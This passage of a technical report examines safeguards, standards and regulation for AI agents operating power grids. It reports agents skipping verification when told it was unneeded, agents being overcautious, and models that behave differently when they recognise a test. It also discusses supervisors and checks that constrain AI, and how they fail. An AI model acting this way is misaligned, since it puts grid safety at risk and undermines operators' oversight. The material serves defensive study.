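| Read-only access | Any command from the agent itself | A harmful action that a dispatcher takes on the agent's advice |
| Narrow permissions | Opening a breaker with a dispatcher's account | A permitted change with a harmful effect |
| Fixed list of commands | Rewriting a line's recorded limit | Opening the wrong line, if opening lines is on the list |
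| Limits on size and rate | A 500 MW change where someone meant 50 MW | Many small changes that add up |
| Physical check | Switching that would overload another line | Switching that looks safe because a record is wrong |
| Interlocks and relays | Connecting a live line to earth | An action that harms the grid but no nearby equipment |
| Safe fallback | Acting on missing data | An emergency in which doing nothing is dangerous |

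### Read-only access

An agent that can only read data can't send a command. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the operational technology (OT) network, preferably along a one-way path, so that the AI has no permanent connection into it. This is the strongest barrier because it doesn't depend on judging whether a command is safe.

This safeguard doesn't stop bad advice, which a dispatcher may follow. It also has to cover every system that feeds grid control, including the outage schedule and the market data.

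### Narrow permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. Credentials should expire when the task is done, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. Software should also check permission at every request, because an agent checked only at startup can keep using access after it has been withdrawn.

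These rules are much stronger when separate software enforces them than when they are only part of the agent's instructions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a layer of such software around an agent working with a model of a transmission grid. The layer's four safety rules held in all 1,416 test runs, with four different LLMs. Without the layer, the agent carried out every action that needed approval without getting it. The layer also takes every number on the operator's screen from the underlying software's results, so the LLM can't put an invented one there. The layer adds only 12 to 16 milliseconds.

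Permission checks don't assess a command's physical effects. The agent in an earlier example would have passed every check, yet it triggered a rise in voltage by lowering a solar plant's output by 40 MW.

### A fixed list of commands

A utility can also restrict an agent to a short list of commands. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) allows four: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. An agent limited to these can't alter a relay setting. The software also rejects any command that names a nonexistent line or gives a number outside the allowed range.

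A correctly formatted command can still be dangerous. In Rafy's main test, checking the format alone let through all 421 unsafe commands. A filter that looked for suspicious wording in the agent's input let through 210.

Lists also go out of date, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated one can give an agent access that nobody intended. For example, a list might allow an agent to open breaker 12, which serves a spare line. If engineers later renumber the breakers and breaker 12 becomes the one that supplies a hospital, the same entry could let the agent disconnect the hospital.

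### Limits on size and rate

A size limit catches a misplaced decimal point, and a rate limit gives people time to notice that something is wrong. Neither works well if it applies only to single commands. An agent allowed to change output by 50 MW every five minutes can change it by 600 MW in an hour. Ten agents with the same limit can together change total output by 500 MW at once. The utility therefore needs a limit on the total change all the agents can make over time.

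Switching is harder to limit because a command to open or close a breaker has no megawatt value to cap. The utility could forbid the agent from opening any line that carries more than, say, 20 MW, but switching a line that carries little power can still disturb the grid. In Spain in April 2025, connecting lightly loaded lines helped to push the voltage up.

### The physical check

A physical check simulates the command in a network model and releases it only if the result stays within limits. Suppose a command would raise a solar plant's output, and the voltage nearby must stay below 1.05 times its normal value. The model puts the present voltage at 1.034 times normal and predicts a rise of 0.012, to 1.046, so the check releases the command.

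However, an independent meter near the plant reads 1.041. Adding the same rise of 0.012 gives 1.053, which is over the limit, so a check that uses the meter blocks the command. The model's error was only 0.007, less than 1% of the normal voltage, but its predicted voltage was only 0.004 below the limit.

An agent would probably have prepared the request using the same model as the first check. It would then have agreed with that check, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that the request was safe, because both relied on the same wrong number. A review by another agent would have the same problem unless that agent had different data.

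### How much do errors in the model matter?

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a 14-bus network with 20 lines, using commands from a random generator rather than an LLM. Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, so these figures don't show how often a real agent would propose a dangerous command.

TwinGridShield released none of the 421 unsafe commands. That was almost guaranteed, because the same model and limits determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones to release. The result shows that the software works as Rafy designed it to, but not that the design would keep a real grid safe.

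Rafy's other test is more informative. The check kept its original model while the "real" grid differed from it. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the check accepted:

| Error in the model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load measurement wrong by up to this much | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| True line ratings lower than modelled by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

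Errors in the loads partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, but the ratings were all wrong in the same direction, so the check overestimated every line's capacity. Leaving winter ratings in use into the summer, as in an earlier example, would have this effect. With even a 5% error in the ratings, the check let through about one in ten unsafe commands.

TwinGridShield uses a simplified calculation, known as DC power flow, that leaves out voltage, so it could not have caught the voltage rise in the solar example. It also examines one command at a time and simulates neither the loss of another component nor the seconds after a switch opens. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the cheaper option brought the flow down to 350 MW but left the grid without N-1 security. TwinGridShield would probably have allowed that option. A check for real operations would need to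 rerun the contingency analysis with each command included.

### Does independent evidence help?

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested checks that use independent meters. The test simulated a local network with 26 solar plants, some of which sent requests to raise their output. One simulation stood in for the real grid. The checks had no access to it and used a separate model, built from records in which Xia could introduce errors.

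Most local networks carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, and many small solar plants connect to only one. A common error is to record the wrong phase, which makes the model predict the rise in voltage on the wrong wires.

Xia's standard check simulates the request and tests the measurements for obvious errors. The independent check also reads four smart meters, chosen where the model predicts the largest voltage rise. It then applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual rise with the prediction. This can reveal an error that a single meter reading can't. For example, if the meter and the model both show a voltage of 1.034 before the change, but half of the change raises it by 0.009 instead of the predicted 0.006, the full change would probably take it to 1.052, above the limit.

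| Check | Unsafe requests approved, with a wrong phase label | Safe requests refused, with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 3% |
| Standard, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 13% | 51% |
| Standard, with a safety margin of 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Standard plus meters | 28% | 21% |
| Standard plus test step | 21% | 3% |
| Standard plus meters and test step | 12% | 22% |

The combined check was about as safe as a 0.5% margin and refused fewer than half as many safe requests. The test step alone halved unsafe approvals with almost no extra refusals. The meters helped less because the utility's records of which phase each meter is on contain the same error. They were more useful when the model had the wrong electrical properties for a line, where the meters alone reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 12% and the test step alone reduced them only to 23%.

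The refusal rates are higher than they would be in normal use, because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the voltage limit. The check with meters alone refused 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only about 1% of those furthest from it. Reading more meters made the combined check stricter, because each meter adds another chance that a measurement error will cause a refusal. With sixteen meters, it refused 37% of safe requests. More accurate meters would help more than additional ones.

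The standard check caught some gross errors in the records. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, it approved no unsafe requests, but it also refused every safe one and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record. When Xia falsified the data, the standard check approved most unsafe requests, while the independent check approved far fewer.

The study covers one small network in a steady state, so it doesn't show how the check would work on a transmission grid or during a fast disturbance. Reading smart meters on demand also takes minutes, which would be too slow for many emergencies.

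### Would an agent check for itself?

Xia also gave the requests to three of Anthropic's models. The agents could run the network model, read meters and try a test step, but nothing forced them to. The table shows how many of 23 unsafe requests with phase-label errors ended with the voltage outside its limits:

| | No enforced check | Rules in the agent's instructions | Enforced independent check |
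|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that trusts the model | 13 | not tested | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agents did much better than the simple program because they usually read the meters without being told to. Written rules didn't clearly help. A program that followed the same rules exactly let 6 of the 23 through, so the rules themselves were probably too crude. The numbers are small, so the differences between the first two columns could easily be due to chance.

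The agents' good habits were also fairly easy to disrupt. In other runs, a company note said that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. The agents were also unnecessarily cautious. Without an enforced check, they released only 68% to 76% of the extra output that would have been safe, while the simple program with the enforced check released 96%.

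Xia then offered Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from requests the check had wrongly passed. In most of these cases, the check had first tested a quarter of the requested change. After a quarter-size step, 44 of the 135 changes that passed were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size step. The smaller step produces a smaller rise, which is harder to distinguish from measurement error. But the check also uses the smaller step for the requests closest to the limit, so step size may not explain the whole difference.

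Enforcement can still help. A simple program that never used the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it then released nothing. A utility can't be sure that its next model will be as careful as Sonnet, and enforcement has little downside if it is.

### Interlocks and relays

After a command leaves the control room, the equipment's own interlocks and relays can still block it. For example, an interlock can stop someone from connecting a live line to earth. Both can work from local signals, so a wrong record in the control room doesn't necessarily affect them.

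Interlocks and relays mostly protect the equipment around them, not the grid as a whole. An interlock may allow an agent to open a healthy line even if that leaves a town dependent on one transformer. A relay acts only after something has gone wrong, and in Spain the disconnections made the voltage rise further. These devices are therefore a poor substitute for the earlier barriers. An agent should also have no way to change their settings, because it could weaken their protection.

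### A safe fallback

The system also needs a rule for when a check refuses a command or can't finish. TwinGridShield then sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the decision to a person or a separately certified controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend deciding in advance when to return to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's performance falls below a set level.

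Doing nothing can be the wrong fallback if the grid is already outside its limits. Suppose a line with a limit of 400 MW is carrying 440 MW, and an agent proposes an action that would reduce this to 410 MW. A check that releases a command only if everything ends up within limits, as TwinGridShield's does, would block it and leave the line at 440 MW. A better check would compare the action with doing nothing, and release it if it reduces the overload without causing a new problem elsewhere.

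Stopping partway through a sequence can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example of a connection that fails halfway through a task. Before the agent takes the first step, the check should therefore cover every point where the sequence might stop.

### Safe reinforcement learning

The barriers so far sit outside the AI. Safe reinforcement learning tries to make the controller itself safer while it trains in a simulator. If the simulator only reports that an action broke a limit, the controller learns little about how to improve. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, therefore turn the limits into a penalty that grows with the number of violations. In simplified form, the controller tries to minimise:

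operating cost + κ × share of lines and voltages outside their limits

Here κ (kappa) sets how much weight safety gets. A "safe" controller in this sense is penalised for breaking a limit, but it can still break one if it expects to gain enough elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues' controller switches lines and rearranges connections inside substations. During training, an LLM reviewed some of its worst actions and suggested alternatives, which the researchers tested in the simulator. The LLM isn't needed once the controller is in use. The results on a 118-bus network were:

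| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an overloaded line | 1.03% | 0.42% |
| Steps with a voltage outside its limits | 4.34% | 1.73% |
| Average time before the simulated grid failed | about 8 hours | about 30 hours |

This is a clear improvement on a hard benchmark but far from good enough for a real grid. Each step represents five minutes, so the better controller would still have an overload in about one step a day and a voltage violation in about five steps a day.

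The safety penalty alone was also unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues added it to another method on a 36-bus network, the share of steps with overloads rose from 1.38% to 1.50% and the share with voltage violations rose from 2.46% to 3.67%. Both fell on the larger network. The choice of penalty also matters. Their overall safety score counts overloads nine times as heavily as voltage violations, which would have been the wrong priority in Spain in April 2025.

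The method doesn't yet cover frequency limits or whether generators stay in step after a fault, so a controller trained this way needs an external check as much as an LLM agent does. Researchers call this combination shielding because separate software blocks the controller's unsafe actions.

### Is it worse to refuse a safe command or release an unsafe one?

Releasing an unsafe command is usually worse, but a check that refuses too much has costs of its own. Suppose a utility receives 10,000 requests close to the limit. Of these, 100 are unsafe and involve a wrong phase label, and the other 9,900 are safe and have correct records. Xia's rates would give:

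| Check | Unsafe requests released | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 | 297 |
| Standard plus test step | 21 | 297 |
| Standard plus meters and test step | 12 | 2,178 |

Here the test step prevents 21 unsafe releases with almost no drawback. Adding the meters prevents nine more but causes 1,881 extra refusals, or 209 for each release prevented. If each refusal wasted $100 of solar power, the meters would be worthwhile only if an unsafe release cost more than about $21,000. They would be more worthwhile if the utility also had errors in its line data or reason to fear falsified measurements.

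Exceeding a local voltage limit by 0.1% for a few minutes may do no damage, so $21,000 could be too much to pay. But it would be worth refusing hundreds of safe commands to stop one that might start a cascade on a transmission grid. The utility should therefore set the strictness of the check separately for each kind of action.

Reviewing refusals also takes dispatchers' time. With the strictest check in the table, about 96% of refusals would be wrong. Dispatchers who had to review them all might start overriding the check out of habit, and it would then no longer stop the commands it was right to refuse.

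### Why trials must come before authority

A utility can't know how well its barriers work until it tests them on its own grid, because the results depend on how accurate its records are. Even in Xia's simulator, checks set to refuse 10% of safe requests refused 15% to 18% in new cases. The difference between a vendor's demonstration and a real control room could be much larger.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing AI away from live equipment first, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps. For a grid agent, the steps could be:

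1. Run the agent and its barriers in a simulator, with wrong records, late measurements and lost connections.
2. Connect real controllers and relays to the simulated grid, to find problems with timing and equipment.
3. Give the agent live data but disconnect its commands, and compare its proposals with what dispatchers do.
4. Let it draft commands for a dispatcher to release.
5. Let it make small changes by itself, on equipment that the grid can afford to lose.

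A similar approach has worked outside the grid. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes reinforcement learning controllers that now run part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa, the supplier, trained them in a detailed simulator, then introduced them one section at a time and left the plant's existing interlocks in place. Preliminary results show that steam use fell by 10% to 15%. The staged introduction is a better precedent for grids than the result, because a gas-processing unit is much easier to isolate than a grid.

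Even after 500 trials with no unsafe release, the true rate of unsafe releases could be as high as 0.76%, or about 1 in 130, by Rafy's calculation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a utility would need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. An agent that proposed 20 actions a day would take more than four years to complete them. Simulators can run this many trials much faster, but they only test the kinds of error that someone has thought to include. The agent's authority should therefore be limited enough that the grid could survive a mistake the trials missed.

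The Australian Signals Directorate goes further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drafting a maintenance schedule might qualify, but switching a transmission line would not. The directorate also advises withdrawing an agent's authority after failures. A utility should do the same after a major change, such as a new language model or a rebuilt substation, because earlier trial results may no longer predict how the agent will behave.

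## What do engineering safety standards require of AI in control systems?

Engineering safety standards offer no accepted way to let a large language model (LLM) carry out a safety function, such as disconnecting a transformer before it catches fire. A utility can use an AI agent alongside such a function if a simpler, independent safeguard keeps the equipment safe when the agent is wrong. The main standards predate LLM agents, and the documents meant to cover these agents are mostly drafts, proposals and voluntary advice.

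### How IEC 61508 works

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could cause harm, how often and how badly. They then reduce any risk that is too high, preferably by designing the hazard out. If that isn't possible, they add protective devices, and they use warnings to users only as a last resort.

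A safety function is a protective action against a particular hazard. Suppose ordinary software controls the voltage at a substation, and about once in ten years it sets the voltage high enough to start a fire in a transformer. The safety function is to disconnect the transformer when the voltage exceeds a fixed limit. If the utility accepts one such fire in 500 years, the function may fail at most once in every 50 times it is needed.

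Now the utility replaces the software with an AI agent that makes the same mistake once a year. To keep the risk of fire the same, the safety function must fail no more than 1 time in 500. That requirement is ten times stricter than before, even though the agent isn't part of the safety function.

A good operating record does little to lower the failure rate that engineers can assume for an AI agent. Under IEC 61508, they can't assume that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it is built to the standard.

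The calculation also depends on the relay being independent of the agent. If the agent could change the relay's threshold, or if both used the same faulty voltage sensor, one error could cause the overvoltage and disable the protection. The standard also requires independent assessors, from a separate person for the least demanding functions to a separate organisation for the most demanding.

The evidence has to stay valid for as long as the equipment is in use. A relay can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, so engineers test it at fixed intervals. For a single relay, the average chance of finding it failed is roughly:

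hidden failure rate × time between tests / 2

With 4 × 10⁻⁷ hidden failures per hour and a test every year, this probability is about 1 in 570, which meets the target of 1 in 500. If a maintenance agent stretched the interval between tests to five years, it would rise to about 1 in 114, and the utility could expect a fire roughly once a century.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a graded reliability requirement for a safety function, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). IEC 61508 has one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously. The last two columns show how much failure-free testing would be needed for 95% confidence that a function reaches the weaker end of each range.

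| SIL | On demand: chance of failure when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Tests needed (on demand) | Years needed (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 3,000 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 30,000 | 34,000 |

In the transformer example, replacing the software with the agent moves the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2. A SIL applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the breaker, so a vendor's claim that an AI model is "SIL 2" would mean little by itself.

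SILs are more common inside power stations, for example for stopping a turbine that spins too fast, than on transmission grids, where protection relays have their own product standards. IEC 61508 covers harm to people, property and the environment, but doesn't directly cover maintaining the electricity supply. The two aims can conflict, so a cascade could happen even if every relay involved met its SIL. Disconnecting is usually the safe state for a transformer or a solar plant, but in Spain in April 2025 each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained connected.

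### Why testing alone can't prove high reliability

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test has to be long enough that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, T is about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years. A single failure during the test would raise T to about 5,400 years.

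Testing 1,000 copies at once would take 3.4 years if their failures were independent. But copies of the same software share the same faults, and 1,000 copies that all run through the same mild winter provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would. The formula is also valid only if the system never changes, someone notices every failure and the test conditions match real use. These requirements are hard to meet for an LLM agent, because vendors replace models often, a wrong voltage setting may do no visible harm for months, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

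Simulators can speed this up and include more of the rare, dangerous conditions, but the result then depends on the engineers' estimate of how often those conditions occur.

Standards therefore rely on other evidence as well. Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on each component, the number of backups and the time between tests. They can't do this for design errors, which IEC 61508 calls systematic failures, because a design error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The standard instead asks for methods that prevent or find such errors, including precise specifications, code reviews, mathematical proofs and tests that trace back to each requirement. It recommends stricter methods at higher SILs. A record of long use can also count as evidence if the conditions were similar and the users recorded failures reliably.

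Most of these methods assume that engineers can state what the software should do in every case and then inspect how it does it. Engineers can inspect the code that runs a neural network, but its answers depend on billions of learned numbers that they cannot inspect in the same way.

### How does ISO/IEC TR 5469 treat AI?

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024 to address this problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It sorts AI by how close it is to a safety function:

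| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | Deciding when a relay disconnects a line |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Checking the relay for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | Helping to write the relay's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Setting the voltage that the relay guards against |
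| D | Kept separate, so that it can't affect the safety function | Writing reports on an isolated computer |

It also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. When the report came out, nobody knew of a suitable set of methods for Class III. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but a deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

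For Class III technology, only level D has a recognised route, which is to keep the AI separate and apply the existing standards to everything else. Level D is also the only level that allows an AI to keep learning while in use, because at every other level its behaviour could drift from what engineers tested.

One measure in TR 5469 is a supervisor, a conventional program that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI only imitates the supervisor and adds nothing. Fixed limits can also fail on slow-responding equipment, which may be impossible to keep within the safe range once it reaches the edge. For such equipment, the supervisor has to act earlier, while a safe state is still reachable. A human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough, and can add to it. In TR 5469's example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from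 a self-driving car because it seems too cautious.

The report also describes statistical tests for AI, assuming that the test data resemble the data in real use. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that such tests are controversial for safety-related software and that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle a "black box". Ladkin also argues that the report's description of AI as a model that answers queries with predictions doesn't fit adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to send commands to equipment. That would matter for an agent that controls voltage. However, the passages Ladkin quotes differ from the published text, which gives prediction only as an example of what a model can compute, so the objection about adaptive control may be weaker than it looks.

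KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, made a more serious criticism in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* in 2022. It objected that the draft's classification ignored the actual risk of the whole system. The published usage levels also ignore this risk, so an agent that adjusts one village transformer and an agent that adjusts a country's transmission voltage could both be at level C.

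### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a company can't comply with it. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3.

*Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project page for Part 1, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design or check safety functions. Companies would apply Part 1 together with existing standards such as IEC 61508. A summary from BSI, the British standards body, adds that the specification covers how security threats can affect safety and goes into detail only on machine learning.

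The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series was still in draft in spring 2026. DIN listed Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May, and *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft whose voting and comment period had closed on 11 April. A utility therefore can't yet rely on a vendor's claim to meet the specification.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) explains why engineers want such rules even while they argue about what AI is. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk. In future, someone might have to explain after an accident why they left out AI that would have prevented it.

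### Security is a separate claim

IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a system into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). A utility might put its SCADA servers in one zone and its AI agent in another, and allow only certain messages through the conduit between them.

The utility then gives each zone and conduit a target security level, according to the kind of attacker it has to withstand:

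| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks by people who know control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources |

Security levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) both run from 1 to 4, but only SILs limit how often a function may fail. Attackers choose when to attack and keep trying until something works, so security levels are not defined by a failure rate.

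A system can therefore meet security or safety requirements without meeting both. An agent that logs in correctly could still set a dangerous voltage with an encrypted command sent through an approved conduit. A relay could also meet SIL 3 but have an easily guessed password. Security and safety requirements sometimes conflict, because security staff want to install updates quickly, while safety engineers need to check that a change hasn't invalidated their safety evidence.

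### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which seven other agencies from six countries co-wrote, is more specific about AI in operational technology (OT) than either IEC standard. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI is suitable for the task, compared with established technology, and manage data and vendors.
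3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, including human involvement and plans for when the AI fails.

Under the second principle, the agencies advise operators to ask vendors which AI features a product contains, where the models run and whether the operator can switch those features off. Vendors should also report signs that their AI may give bad advice or act inappropriately. This information would be especially useful to a utility whose new control equipment included an AI agent it hadn't requested.

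The agencies' clearest limit is their warning that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". "Safety" here means functional safety, so the warning clearly rules out an LLM that decides when a relay disconnects a transformer. It applies less clearly to an LLM that adjusts voltage within normal limits while independent relays protect the equipment. The agencies' separate advice to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop covers that case better.

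All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT requires. The AI standards they recommend cover cybersecurity, so meeting them would do little to show that an agent chooses safe voltages.

### ISA's bright line

The International Society of Automation (ISA), which helps develop the IEC 62443 series, hosted a group of equipment suppliers that wanted a simpler rule. Their proposal appeared in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. It depends on the type of AI and on how critical the controlled system is:

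| Criticality | Generative AI, such as LLMs | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Advises, and a person decides | May act alone |
| Middle | Advises, and a person decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing calls the person who decides a "command broker". For the grid, its highest level covers control systems whose failure or misuse could lead to a cascading outage. The briefing draws its "bright line" between the highest and middle levels, which is confusing because its rule for generative AI is the same at both. It allows LLMs to act alone only at the lowest level.

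The ban on autonomous LLMs in critical systems agrees with the joint guidance, but the permission for machine learning is much harder to defend. The briefing argues that engineers can test machine learning because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. However, a deterministic model can still give the same wrong output every time. TR 5469 notes that many trained models are deterministic in use, yet engineers still have to describe their performance with statistics because there are too many possible inputs to test.

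In one of the briefing's own fictional cases, a machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric-car charging station can draw. An AI assistant recommends a limit based on the forecast, the operator accepts it, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The error comes from the kind of AI that the proposal would allow to act alone, and the command broker doesn't detect it. Checking the limit against live SCADA data, as the fictional investigators suggest, would be a better remedy than a rule about the type of AI.

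The group has delivered an 18-page briefing and promised more cases in later editions. The briefing isn't an official ISA position and contains no pass-or-fail test for products. Its backing is still significant, because participants came from NERC and from large suppliers such as ABB, Hitachi and Schneider Electric.

### EPRI's SAFERai.power

EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power on 6 August to give utilities a common way to assess AI before they deploy it. The project is meant to produce a risk framework, templates for evidence and an open-source assessment tool. It has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the grid operators PJM and MISO.

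EPRI's project website, *SAFERai.power*, describes four degrees of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards would become stricter as an agent gained more access or could do more damage. This should work better than ISA's line, because a forecasting model that controls a large power station would face stricter rules than an LLM that drafts emails.

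EPRI also plans to collect vendors' evidence separately from evidence about each utility's installation. A vendor can show that its agent chooses good voltages on a test grid, but only the utility can show that it gave the agent the right permissions and an accurate network model.

So far, EPRI has published a plan and a list of members. Version 1.0 of the framework is due in months 13 to 18 of the project, probably no earlier than the second half of 2027. The full toolkit is due in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, and some sell AI that utilities would assess with the framework. EPRI says that larger fees don't buy more influence, but outside reviewers should still check whether the finished tests are strict enough.

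### Two voltage agents

Suppose two LLM agents work on the same grid. One recommends voltage settings to a dispatcher, and the other sends settings to generators and transformers every five minutes without the dispatcher's approval. The grid's relays were designed on the assumption that they would face one dangerous setting a year, and they should fail at most 1 time in 500.

The advisory agent makes 20 recommendations a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, or about seven a year. If dispatchers caught 57% of them, as the students did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, about three a year would get through. The utility could then expect a fire about once in 160 years instead of once in 500. Even though a person approves every setting, the utility would need better advice, more careful review or better relays.

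The closed-loop agent sends 288 settings a day. At the same error rate, about 105 a year would be dangerous. An independent limiter that missed 1 in 100 of these would let through about one a year, which the relays could handle. But a limiter the utility depends on this heavily is itself a safety function and needs a SIL. The calculation also fails if the limiter and the agent rely on the same wrong record.

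Under TR 5469, both agents are probably at usage level C, because their mistakes affect how often the relays have to act. If an LLM is Class III, the report gives no known method for that level. The utility would then have to move the agents to level D by showing that nothing they recommend or send can undermine the protection. This is a strong reason to use a simple limiter with a narrow range, and to apply it to the dispatcher's approved settings too.

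The ISA proposal would allow the advisory agent but not the closed-loop one, at least on a transmission grid. EPRI's categories would probably place the closed-loop agent under guarded autonomy. Taken together, the standards and guidance suggest that the utility should collect this evidence:

| Evidence | Agent that recommends settings | Agent that changes settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Effects of a dispatcher following wrong advice | Effects of wrong, late, repeated and missing commands |
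| Protection | Relays that can cope with the errors dispatchers miss | The same, plus an independent limiter with its own SIL |
| Performance | How often the advice is dangerous, and how often dispatchers approve it | Dangerous settings per year, with the conditions tested and the statistical uncertainty |
| Security | A separate zone that receives data but can't send commands | A conduit that accepts only voltage settings for named equipment, with a target security level |
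| Fallback | Proof that staff can set the voltage without the agent | Tests of the switch to conventional control, including in the middle of a task |
| Records | The advice, the data behind it and the dispatcher's decision | Every command and its inputs, under the agent's own identity |
| Changes | New tests after a change of model or grid | A fixed model version, and a safety review before any change |

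Performance is the hardest item to demonstrate for the closed-loop agent. The utility would need three years of realistic operation with no dangerous setting getting past the limiter to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a year. By then it would probably have replaced the language model, and it would have to show that the old results still applied or start the three years again.

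## Which grid rules and laws apply to AI agents?

A company that uses an AI agent on the grid stays legally responsible for what the agent does, although very few binding rules mention such agents. North American rules are strict for the control centres that run the transmission grid, but hardly apply to local networks and home batteries. The EU has a general law on AI, but its main duties for electricity don't start until December 2027 and may not cover an agent used only to save money.

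### Who writes and enforces the North American rules?

The US Congress made grid reliability standards enforceable in 2005. NERC writes the standards, FERC approves them, and either can enforce them, as FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains. Most Canadian provinces also enforce NERC standards, under their own laws.

In the US, penalties for violating NERC reliability standards can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a briefing for power generators, notes that even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. NERC considers whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated and had a compliance programme. The briefing leaves open whether a violation by an AI system would be treated the same as one by a person. It probably would, because the standards bind the company.

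Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have adopted a standard in 2026 specifically for AI that operates the grid. NERC published a review of its cybersecurity standards in January, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the new risks the review was meant to consider. FERC's July order on AI facilities treats data centres as electricity users, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

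### Who may run the control room?

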